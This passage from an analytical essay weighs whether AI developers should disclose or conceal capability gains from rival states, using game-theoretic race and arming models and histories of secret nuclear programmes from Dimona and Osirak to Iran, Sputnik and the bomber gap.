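| Small state ends up armed | 50% | 31% |
| Chance of attack if it is armed | 13% | 40% |
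| Chance of attack if it is unarmed | 50% | 40% |
| Overall chance of attack | 32% | 40% |

Ambiguity makes an unarmed state safer, but it makes an armed state much less safe, because some opportunists attack it by mistake. It raises the overall risk here because the small state arms less often, so more opportunists will risk an attack in the hope that it is unarmed. The small state may still prefer ambiguity, accepting a higher risk of attack in order to spend less on weapons. If it loses 12 when attacked unarmed and 2 when attacked armed, and spends 2 when it tries to arm, its average loss is about 4.8 under ambiguity and 5.1 under disclosure. With other numbers, ambiguity could lower the risk of attack or leave the small state worse off.

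Baliga and Sjöström also let the big power's leader send a message before the small state decides whether to arm. In one equilibrium, the leaders who demand inspections are opportunists, who want to know whether an attack would be safe. Doves and hawks both send conciliatory messages, since an inspection wouldn't change what either does and both prefer that the small state not arm. So a demand for transparency can come from the leader a weak state most needs to keep secrets from. Conciliatory messages lose their effect if hawks are too common relative to doves.

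In this model, weapons protect their owner once they exist. Baliga and Sjöström leave unfinished programmes to later work, noting that a state partway through a programme might be vulnerable to attack. Most AI projects would be at that stage. Doubt about whether a state already has AI systems it could defend itself with may deter a rival. But the state can't easily create that doubt without also creating doubt about whether it will soon have such systems, which may provoke the rival.

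*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a nation that faces one adversary inclined to attack weakness and another inclined to attack a growing power before it becomes strong. Suppose the first attacks only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the nation is weak, and the second only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that the nation is growing stronger. If both think the two conditions are equally likely, neither attacks, but proof of either condition would lead one of them to attack. Whether ambiguity is an equilibrium depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

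### When a rival responds by racing

A rival that learns of a gain could try to catch up instead of attacking. Researchers have used several models of technology races to study whether this makes developers neglect safety. In these models, disaster means an accident with the technology that harms everyone. The models therefore help assess whether openness is safe overall, but not whether it makes an attack more likely.

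*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity. When μ is higher, winning depends more on capability and less on cutting corners.

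The model compares three states of knowledge. Teams may know nobody's capability, including their own; they may know only their own; or they may know everyone's. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
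| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the danger when enmity is high and capability matters a lot, but can lower it when enmity is low. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when the other is also weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes large risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, even if both are strong. As the importance of capability (μ) rises, two weak teams become rare much faster than two evenly matched ones.

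Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share more when skill matters little and enmity is low, and to keep their knowledge private when skill matters more or enmity is higher. They add that this secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, which matters when the alternative to an agreement may be an attack.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the race. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, after subtracting what they spend on safety, state 1 wins with probability

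e^(mk₁) ÷ (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, state 1 wins about 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 10, and over 99 per cent if m is 50.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, public knowledge of capabilities makes disaster less likely than private knowledge unless m is high, meaning that even a small lead nearly guarantees victory. When m is low, luck matters a lot, so a state gains little by cutting corners. A state that knows it is far behind may also compete less hard, whereas under private knowledge a state that only suspects it is weak takes risks to compensate. When m is high, states that know they are close compete by lowering safety. In the main numerical example, private knowledge becomes safer when m passes 6.

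They use the launch of Sputnik to show the effect of a public demonstration in a close race. Before October 1957, the United States underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. After the launch he made it a priority, and an American satellite followed within four months. The United States responded to its rival's sudden gain by working faster and did not attack preventively, though a satellite launch threatened American power much less than a decisive AI system might.

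Decisiveness can rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much a given effort would achieve. By 1942 the American and British governments were far more confident. If AI follows the same course, publishing results could reduce the risk of accidents early on and increase it near the end. Bas and Coe found that a rival waits to attack until a weapon seems imminent. News of a late breakthrough might therefore make both accidents and attacks more likely, which strengthens the case for hiding it if the developer can.

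Neither of these race models includes the inference from silence, because the teams or states are assigned public or private knowledge and don't choose whether to disclose. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest voluntary disclosure and spying as extensions. In a real race, a state that kept its progress private could also face unravelling.

### What RAND's models assume about information

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one with less attention to risk. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own, but both know all the payoffs and agree about the risks. The first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates is first with probability x, which is less than half. If either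 accelerates, both pay a cost c. Each country does best by accelerating, whatever the other does, if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, the left side is 16. If c is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate although both would be better off if neither did. If c is 20, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

Secrecy matters in the second case. Restraint gives each country 60 if the other also holds back, but only 24 if the other accelerates. Acceleration gives it 56 if the other holds back and 40 if the other accelerates. A country should therefore accelerate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that its rival is secretly doing so. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues stress verification. They consider it even more important when countries choose repeatedly, because a threat to punish acceleration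 works only if the acceleration can be detected. They leave private information about payoffs and risks to future work. Countries in the model also can't attack each other, so it can explain why a suspicious rival would speed up but not why it would attack.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) opens with a game between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. The game is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so sabotage is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Hiding progress would not prevent sabotage, because neither side is waiting for evidence before it acts. Root finds that competition becomes worse when he adds repeated play, the option of preemptive strikes, or "wonder weapons" produced by AGI breakthroughs. Accumulating risks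 such as misuse or misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

Repetition helps cooperation in one of these models and hurts it in the other, so the result depends heavily on how the modeller sets up the payoffs. The effect of secrecy also depends on this setup, since secrecy can matter a great deal if a rival attacks only above some level of suspicion, and not at all if sabotage is worthwhile whatever the rival suspects.

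### Comparing openness and concealment over a year

A 12-month example with invented inputs can show how suspicion and discovery combine. An open developer faces a constant shock hazard of 0.5 per cent a month from its rival, which gives a 5.8 per cent chance of attack over the year. A developer that hides its progress faces 0.2 per cent a month from suspicion alone. In each month there is also a chance d that the rival discovers the hidden gain, and the discovery leads to an attack with a probability of 15 per cent. The total risk for the hidden developer is

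1 − 0.998¹² × [1 − 0.15 × (1 − (1 − d)¹²)]

If d, the monthly chance of discovery, is 1 per cent, the rival has an 11 per cent chance of discovering the gain during the year and the total risk of attack is about 4.0 per cent, so hiding is safer. If d is 5 per cent, the chance of discovery during the year is 46 per cent and the total risk is about 9.1 per cent, so openness is safer. The two policies carry equal risk when d is about 2.2 per cent.

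That break-even point moves a long way when one of the other inputs changes:

| Change to the example | Monthly chance of discovery at which the policies break even |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Open hazard of 1% a month instead of 0.5% | 7.6% |
| Hidden hazard from suspicion of 0.4% a month instead of 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 30% chance of attack after discovery instead of 15% | 1.0% |

Hiding can be safer only if suspicion alone is less dangerous than openness. If it is, whether hiding is safer depends on how likely discovery is and how the rival would react to it. With the original monthly hazards, hiding is safer even if discovery is certain, as long as the chance of attack after discovery is below about 3.5 per cent.

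These inputs also depend on one another. The hazard from suspicion would rise if other developers began to prove themselves harmless, as in the Bayes example. A rival might be more likely to attack after discovering a hidden gain than after being told of the same gain, because it has to wonder what else it has missed. A developer may also misjudge how well it can keep a secret. If it puts the monthly chance of discovery at 1 per cent, hiding appears to cut its risk by nearly a third, but hiding raises the risk by more than half if the true chance is 5 per cent.

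## Weapons programmes hidden from possible attackers

States that tried to build nuclear weapons in secret provide the closest historical evidence on how often rivals discover a hidden advance and what they do next. These states usually hid their programmes because they expected a stronger country to stop them if it found out.

### Who hides, and how often it works

In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang studies how states pursue nuclear weapons, whereas most earlier research was about why they do. Some states, such as Japan and Sweden, hedge by preparing the technology but stopping short of building a bomb. Others sprint, building openly and as fast as they can because nobody can stop them. In sheltered pursuit, a great power tolerates and protects a weaker state's programme because it needs that state for something else. States that hide put secrecy ahead of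 speed because they expect force or sanctions if others discover the programme.

According to Shaw's (2022) review of *Seeking the Bomb*, Narang predicts that a state will try to build a bomb only if it faces an acute threat, has no formal guarantee of protection from a great power, and has a domestic consensus in favour of the bomb. It then sprints if it is too strong for others to stop. If it is vulnerable, it needs a great power to shelter it, and it hides its programme if it can't get that shelter.

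At least 29 countries have worked towards nuclear weapons, 19 have tried to build them and 10 have succeeded, according to *A look at how countries go nuclear*, an MIT article based on an interview with Narang. Of the ten states that tried to build the bomb in secret, only South Africa succeeded, according to *Seeking The Bomb*, Switzer's (2024) review of Narang's book.

| Strategy | States that tried to build a bomb | States that succeeded |
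|---|---|---|
| Sprinting (United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India) | 6 | 6 |
| Sheltered pursuit (Israel, Pakistan, North Korea) | 3 | 3 |
| Hiding (South Africa, Iraq, Libya, Syria, Taiwan, South Korea and others) | 10 | 1 |

On these counts, every state that tried to build a bomb and failed had hidden its programme. This does not show that hiding made them fail, because the states that hid were the ones that others could stop. The sprinters succeeded because they were powerful, and Libya would not have become powerful by working in the open. To judge whether secrecy helped the hiders, one would need to know how the same states would have fared without it, but Narang's coding has no case of a vulnerable, unprotected state sprinting.

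Discovery has more often led to pressure than to bombing. The United States was able to make Taiwan and South Korea stop because both relied on it for their defence. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain, during which Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts. Narang told MIT that leaders who hide a programme often calculate that, if caught, they will lose the programme but stay in power. Bashar al-Assad of Syria lost his reactor in 2007 and stayed in power for another 17 years. A leader who reasons this way will risk discovery even if the chance of success is small.

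Narang's model classifies over 85 per cent of the historical cases correctly, but Switzer regards it as a rule of thumb rather than a testable statistical model. He objects that a signed treaty doesn't show whether a threatened state believes its protector will fight, which is what matters to that state. Shaw points out that Narang leaves out states that never seriously considered nuclear weapons, so his theory can't explain their restraint. States also change strategy. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang 2017), which first set out the four strategies, treats each as a choice that a state makes at a given time, and Iraq's choice changed after an attack.

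### How South Africa kept its secret

South Africa hid the progress of its nuclear weapons programme better than it hid the programme's existence. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and the Soviet Union alerted the United States. Under pressure from several governments, South Africa abandoned the test but continued the programme. In 1981 its foreign minister, Pik Botha, told American leaders that the country had expanding nuclear "capacities", but according to MIT's account, the US government had little concrete information about them. South Africa completed six bombs, dismantled them, and announced in 1993 that they had existed.

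Narang attributes South Africa's success in hiding its weapons programme to poor American intelligence coverage of the southern hemisphere and to South Africa being very good at obscuring what its enrichment plant could do. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. It can produce fuel for power stations or, if taken further, material for bombs. South Africa mined uranium and had a power station to supply, so it could give a civilian reason for owning the plant.

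Neither superpower wanted South Africa to have the bomb, and both thought it quite likely that the country was building one, but neither attacked. In the terms of the arming models, neither considered a South African bomb dangerous enough to justify a strike. Secrecy therefore may not have been what prevented an attack. It probably did save South Africa from heavier sanctions and from demands to open its plant, which might have stopped the programme as surely as an attack.

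The South African government concealed its bombs while the programme was vulnerable, but it also planned how to reveal them. If the country came under serious threat, the government would tell Western governments about the bombs privately, hoping they would intervene on its side. If they did not, it would test a bomb or display one. This plan addressed a problem shown in Slantchev's models, in which a state can't deter anyone with strength it conceals.

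### Israel's deception at Dimona

In 1957 France secretly agreed to help Israel build a reactor at Dimona, along with an underground plant for extracting plutonium. When American diplomats asked about the site in 1960, Israeli officials described it at different times as a textile plant and a metallurgical research centre. That December the prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, admitted that it was a reactor but insisted it was for peaceful purposes.

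President Kennedy demanded visits to Dimona, and American scientists toured the site roughly once a year until 1969, but Israel hid the underground plant from them and they found no proof of weapons work. The historian Avner Cohen concludes in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998) that Israel already had a rudimentary nuclear capability just before the Six-Day War in June 1967. The visits let Israel offer false reassurance, which hides a programme better than silence does because it makes an innocent explanation easier to believe.

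Narang classes Israel's programme as "sheltered pursuit" because the United States could have stopped it and chose not to. Switzer attributes that choice to a short-term American interest in access to the Middle East. Israel's deception made the choice easier, because a president without proof of a weapons programme did not have to decide what to do about one. In 1969 President Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, reached a private understanding that Israel would neither test a bomb nor declare that it had one, and that the United States would stop pressing it. Cohen calls the resulting policy "opacity". Other governments have long believed that Israel has nuclear weapons, but Israel has never officially confirmed it.

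Under opacity, a rival knows or is nearly sure that the weapons exist, but nothing has been made public that would force it to respond. This differs from the ambiguity in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where the rival doesn't know whether the weapons exist. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had threatened in December 1960 to invade if Israel were building a bomb, and an Israeli announcement would have made it hard for him or his successor to do nothing. An AI developer might similarly avoid provoking a response by playing down a breakthrough that foreign intelligence services already know about, if the foreign government would prefer not to act but would find it humiliating to ignore a public boast.

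Egypt knew where Israel's Dimona reactor was, and its reconnaissance aircraft flew over the site in May 1967. The flights added to Israeli leaders' fears of an air attack in the weeks before Israel struck first. Discovery can thus make a crisis more dangerous, because the owner may decide to fight while the programme is still intact.

### Iraq before and after the strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had not hidden it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, was overseeing it. Israel feared that Iraq would eventually use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb.

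According to Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on several new Iraqi sources, the strike forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route to the bomb but also triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed before. The new programme was grossly inefficient, yet Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability a decade later. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that a preventive attack can increase the long-term risk that the target will build a bomb.

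Others count the strike as a success. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva contrasts the claim that Israel permanently ended Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions with the work of political scientist Dan Reiter, whose 2004 policy brief *The Osiraq Myth* challenged that claim. Whether the strike succeeded depends on what Iraq would have done without it. If Saddam would have used Osirak to make a bomb in the 1980s, the strike caused a valuable delay, even though it hardened his resolve. If he had not yet decided to build one, as Braut-Hegghammer's findings suggest, Israel may have provoked the programme it was trying to prevent.

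Iraq's secrecy worked well for most of the next ten years. The extent of the programme surprised the UN inspectors who entered after the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative. American planners began the war with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). The attackers could not bomb plants they didn't know about. The programme ended because Iraq was defeated in a war over Kuwait and had to accept inspections afterwards.

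*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, warns that a strike can drive a nuclear programme into secrecy and give the attacker a false sense of security. Both could follow a strike on an AI company. Like Iraq, which lost a reactor in 1981 but kept its scientists, the company could probably rebuild, and it would have a much stronger motive to conceal its later work. A rival that foresees this might conclude that it would have to strike repeatedly, or that it should wait until a single strike could do lasting damage.

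### Syria's reactor and what followed its discovery

With North Korean help, Syria secretly built a reactor at al-Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates, and disguised the building with false walls and a false roof. It put no obvious air defences around the site because they would have attracted attention. Narang remarks that nobody expected Assad to try to hide a North Korean reactor above ground, and that he "came within weeks of the finish line", meaning a working reactor. To make a bomb, Syria would still have had to run the reactor and then extract plutonium from the used fuel.

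Early in 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building. Its prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush refused, partly because American intelligence agencies were confident that the building held a reactor but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme to go with it. Israel destroyed the reactor on its own on 6 September 2007. It wanted to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material into the Euphrates.

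Israel and the United States had the same photographs but chose differently. Israel is Syria's neighbour and had fought several wars against it, while the United States had much less to fear from a Syrian bomb. Being discovered can therefore be harmless or disastrous for a hider, depending on who finds out. The timing also fits Bas and Coe's model, in which the observer attacks when the programme is about to succeed. Syria had hidden its work through the period when diplomacy might have worked, so Israel believed it had only months to decide when it found the reactor.

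Secrecy also made Syria easier to attack. Osirak was under international inspection, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for striking it. Few governments protested when Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007. Syria could hardly complain of losing a reactor it had never declared, and it claimed that Israel had hit an unused military building. Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike until 2018, which spared Assad a public humiliation and so reduced the pressure on him to retaliate. An AI developer would have the same difficulty as Syria if a rival sabotaged a secret project it had denied having, because protesting would mean admitting that the project existed.

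### China's bomb and the American decision to wait

China did little to hide that it wanted a bomb, and American satellites and spy planes photographed its nuclear sites in the early 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, describes the American response. President Kennedy considered a Chinese bomb a grave danger. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help to stop the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials meanwhile studied options including air strikes and covert sabotage.

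The case for an attack weakened as officials examined it more closely. Robert Johnson, who analysed the question at the State Department, argued in 1964 that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. He also doubted that the United States had identified every important site, so an attack might only delay the bomb. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than start an unprovoked attack at that time. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

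In Powell's terms, the expected shift in power was too small to make war worthwhile. The officials could see roughly what China was doing, and what they saw helped persuade them that they could tolerate it. So a state that sees a rival's programme clearly won't necessarily attack if it is already much stronger and expects to remain so.

But American knowledge was far from complete. In August 1964 intelligence analysts recognised that China's test site was nearly ready, but they expected no test before the end of the year because they did not think China had enough material for a bomb. They were looking for plutonium, and China used enriched uranium. The mistake probably made little difference, since the president's advisers had already prepared themselves for a test. But if they had been inclined to attack just before the test, they might well have misjudged when it would happen.

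### Iran, where inspectors knew the declared sites

Iran hid parts of its nuclear programme before it opened them to inspection. An opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and in 2009 American, British and French leaders exposed another, inside a mountain at Fordow. In a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Narang considers the agreement one of very few measures that have moved a state from hiding back to hedging. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the limits.

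Inspections had never guaranteed Iran's safety. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz around 2010 even though inspectors were visiting the plant. On 13 June 2025 Israel began a bombing campaign, which the United States joined nine days later. The IAEA estimated that Iran then held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, to roughly 90 per cent. Iran denied wanting a bomb. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, cited Iran's enriched uranium as a reason for attacking, so the inspectors' figures became part of the public case for the war.

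A rival could use an AI project's published results in the same way. But Iran's case doesn't show that silence would have been safer. Iran's earlier concealment had given Israel and the United States reasons to doubt its word, and both had their own intelligence on the programme. One could equally argue that Iran suffered because it was open about its growing stockpile while leaving its intentions in doubt.

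The bombing has left outsiders knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by late June 2025 for their safety, its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council (Yeni Şafak, *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, 2026). By mid-November 2026 they had still not returned to the key sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) reports one exception, a September visit to the Bushehr power plant. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its reporting obligations, the first such referral in 20 years.

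On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel's bombing began that day, and they may never have entered the plant. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the agency still can't confirm exactly where the plant is. Diplomats suspect that it lies in a network of tunnels that the attackers also targeted. Israel had been preparing its campaign for months, so the declaration did not cause the attack, but it came too late to reassure anyone.

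Iran may have several reasons for keeping inspectors out. It is using access to the damaged sites to bargain. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026), Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said inspectors could not enter the sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. A state that has just been bombed may also fear that inspectors' reports would help the attackers choose their next targets. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that failure to verify where the uranium is does not prove that Iran has diverted it to a weapon. Grossi said in October he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites.

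Uncertainty about its nuclear programme did not protect Iran from attack. Its nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, after eight months in which inspectors could not enter the main ones. The opening strikes also killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, so the attackers clearly wanted to do more than set back the nuclear programme. This makes it hard to tell how much their uncertainty about the uranium contributed to the decision to attack.

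### What predicts an attack

Case histories tend to favour dramatic episodes. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), looked for general patterns in a dataset of every known instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They write on the political science site Good Authority that they began the work after Israel's 2007 strike on Syria. The dataset includes wartime attacks, such as Allied strikes on German facilities in the Second World War and strikes on Iranian ones during the Iran-Iraq War, and surprise attacks in peacetime, such as the one on Osirak. It also includes attacks that leaders considered but did not carry out, such as the one the United States considered against China.

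Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that attacks on nuclear programmes are relatively rare. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking when it felt highly threatened by the prospect of another country getting the bomb. They trace this sense of threat to a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the country seeking the bomb, and conflicting foreign policy interests. Contrary to earlier arguments, they did not find that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation held attackers back, because states accepted serious consequences when they thought the threat was great enough.

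None of these three factors depends on how well the target hides its progress. If they matter most, a developer in a country on good terms with its rival could be open at little risk, while one in a hostile country would be in danger as soon as the rival learned enough, however it found out. A government's record and aims would then affect the risk more than a company's release schedule. Secrecy and the act of hiding itself could still affect how threatened the rival feels, but a study of which countries become targets can't easily separate those effects.

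The finding about retaliation conflicts less than it first appears to with the models, in which a more damaging war makes an attack less likely. Fuhrmann and Kreps studied attacks on countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons and could threaten mostly conventional retaliation. A state that is willing to risk missiles or air raids may still be unwilling to risk losing its cities.

### How much the nuclear record can tell us about AI

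Ten cases are too few to give a precise success rate. Even if the ten states that hid programmes were a random sample of all states that might do so, one success in ten would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They are not a random sample, and one state's failure can affect the next state's attempt. After 1981, for example, any government planning a reactor knew about the attack on Osirak.

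The record probably omits some states that began a hidden programme, gave up and told nobody. If there were five such states, the success rate would fall from 10 to about 7 per cent, and the share of hiders stopped by outsiders would fall from at most 90 per cent to at most 60. Hiding would then look less productive but also less dangerous. Historians know as much as they do about South Africa's programme mainly because its government chose to disclose it. Narang expects more states to hide programmes in future and says that hiders are "getting smarter", which would make the past rate of discovery a poor guide to how many will be found.

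Visibility doesn't reliably predict which programmes were attacked either. Preventive strikes hit the hidden reactor in Syria, but also the declared one at Osirak and the inspected plants in Iran. China worked largely in view and nobody attacked it before it had the bomb, though its size and remoteness made an attack unattractive. South Africa and Israel escaped attack while outsiders knew that their facilities existed but not what they had achieved there. An AI company today is in a position more like theirs than like that of Syria's secret site, but two cases can't establish that partial secrecy is safe.

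Hiding probably slows an AI developer less than it slowed these states. The states Narang calls hiders gave up speed for secrecy, and Iraq's secret route to the bomb was slower than the one it had lost. An AI company that deploys a system only internally forgoes sales and what it would learn from customers, but its research need not slow down, so it will be more tempted to hide an advance than they were.

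The historical evidence is weakest for the case that matters most for AI, an attack by one nuclear power on another. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel or the United States bombed them. The nearest precedent is from 1969, when the Soviet Union and China fought along their border and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. China had tested its first bomb five years earlier. The Soviet Union did not attack, even though it had far more weapons and knew where the main Chinese plants were. If American and Chinese leaders are at least as cautious, they are unlikely to bomb each other's AI projects, whether or not the developers hide their progress. Such caution is less likely to prevent sabotage, since Stuxnet damaged Natanz without starting a war.

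## What rivals believed when they could not see

Israel knew where Osirak and al-Kibar were before it bombed them. More often, governments have had to guess what a rival was hiding, and historians can now check many of those guesses. If secrecy leads rivals to assume the worst, governments should usually have overestimated what their rivals had.

### The German bomb and the Allied one

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Europe, including Leo Szilard, feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted. It mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, which both men took as a possible sign of weapons work. Germany did have a secret uranium project, but in 1942 its leaders decided not to try to build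 a bomb. According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay about mistaken arms races, they expected a bomb to come too late to affect the war, they lacked materials and workers, and the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not guarantee that fission wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

The Allies did not learn of this decision, and they attacked a programme that posed little threat. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos sabotaged a plant in Norway that supplied Germany with heavy water, a material for reactors. American bombers hit the plant that November, and early in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying some of the remaining stock, killing civilians on board. British intelligence had come to doubt that Germany had a large bomb project, but Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American one, wanted proof. American investigators found it among German scientists' papers in Strasbourg in late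 1944. The Allies were already at war with Germany, so these attacks were much less risky for them than peacetime sabotage would have been.

*Are you really in a race?* argues that the main effect of the scare was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade, though that figure is speculative. Fear of Germany certainly drew scientists into the Manhattan Project, but a British committee had already concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The project also continued after Strasbourg, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left it for reasons of conscience.

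The Allies hid their nuclear project, and Germany and the Soviet Union drew opposite conclusions about it. In 1940 Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. Situational Awareness, an essay series that urges American AI companies to guard their secrets far more closely, credits this silence with ruining the German project. The German physicist Walther Bothe had measured graphite wrongly and thought it unsuitable, and without Fermi's figures to correct him, Germany turned to heavy water, which was scarce. In the historian Mark Walker's less dramatic account, German officials knew that purer graphite might work but thought it too expensive. Either way, German physicists believed they were ahead. When news of Hiroshima reached ten of them, held by the British at a country house in August 1945, some at first refused to believe it.

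Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, drew a better conclusion from the same silence. In 1942, while serving in the army, he looked through recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he inferred that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to resume Soviet nuclear research. He had already sent the physicist Igor Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says Stalin may never have seen the letter.

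Soviet spies had stronger evidence by then. *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, describes how Soviet leaders assumed that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future until reports of British and American work began to arrive in 1941. An archive's summary of a letter by Kurchatov attributes the small programme that Stalin started in the winter of 1942–43 to both his scientists and his spies. But silence did play a part. In 1940, Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Kurchatov's colleague Igor Golovin, quoted on the bookseller's history blog JF Ptak Science Books, said that the lack of any American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

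Flyorov could infer this because American physicists had published so much until 1940. German physicists could have noticed the same gap in publications, but they probably thought too highly of their own work to suspect that anyone had overtaken them.

### Bombers at an air show

In the 1950s the Soviet Union was largely closed to foreigners, and military parades were one of their few chances to see its new weapons. At an air display in 1955, ten of its new long-range Bison bombers flew past the reviewing stand more than once in different formations, so foreign observers thought they saw at least 20. They assumed that some aircraft were always under repair, so they inferred that there were about 40 in all, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*. Arms Control Wonk (2012) gives a slightly different version, in which ten Bisons and Bears, another long-range bomber, flew past six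 times.

In 1954, American agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 100 heavy jet bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956 they raised this to 400 Bisons, plus 300 propeller-driven Bears. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in its long-range force, so the forecast made before the display was much closer. The agencies admitted that their evidence was sometimes fragmentary and that they had also relied on "judgments of how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements". They assumed that the Soviet Union wanted a large bomber fleet, as the United States did.

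In July 1956 the United States began photographing Soviet bases from U-2 spy planes, which flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. The photographs gave the White House grounds to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers. But the CIA couldn't reveal its source when it cut its estimates of Soviet bombers, and members of Congress who didn't know about the U-2 distrusted the change. When a government hides how it knows something, other people can go on believing a false alarm after the government has stopped believing it.

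*Are you really in a race?* blames the error for an American build-up to more than 2,500 bombers. This probably overstates the error's effect, because supporters of air power had wanted a larger fleet since at least 1948, when a presidential commission asked for 120 more bombers than Truman thought advisable. Correcting the error also helped cause the next one, because when American analysts learned that the Soviet Union was building few bombers, they supposed it had cut back to concentrate on missiles.

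### Four launchers where analysts expected 140

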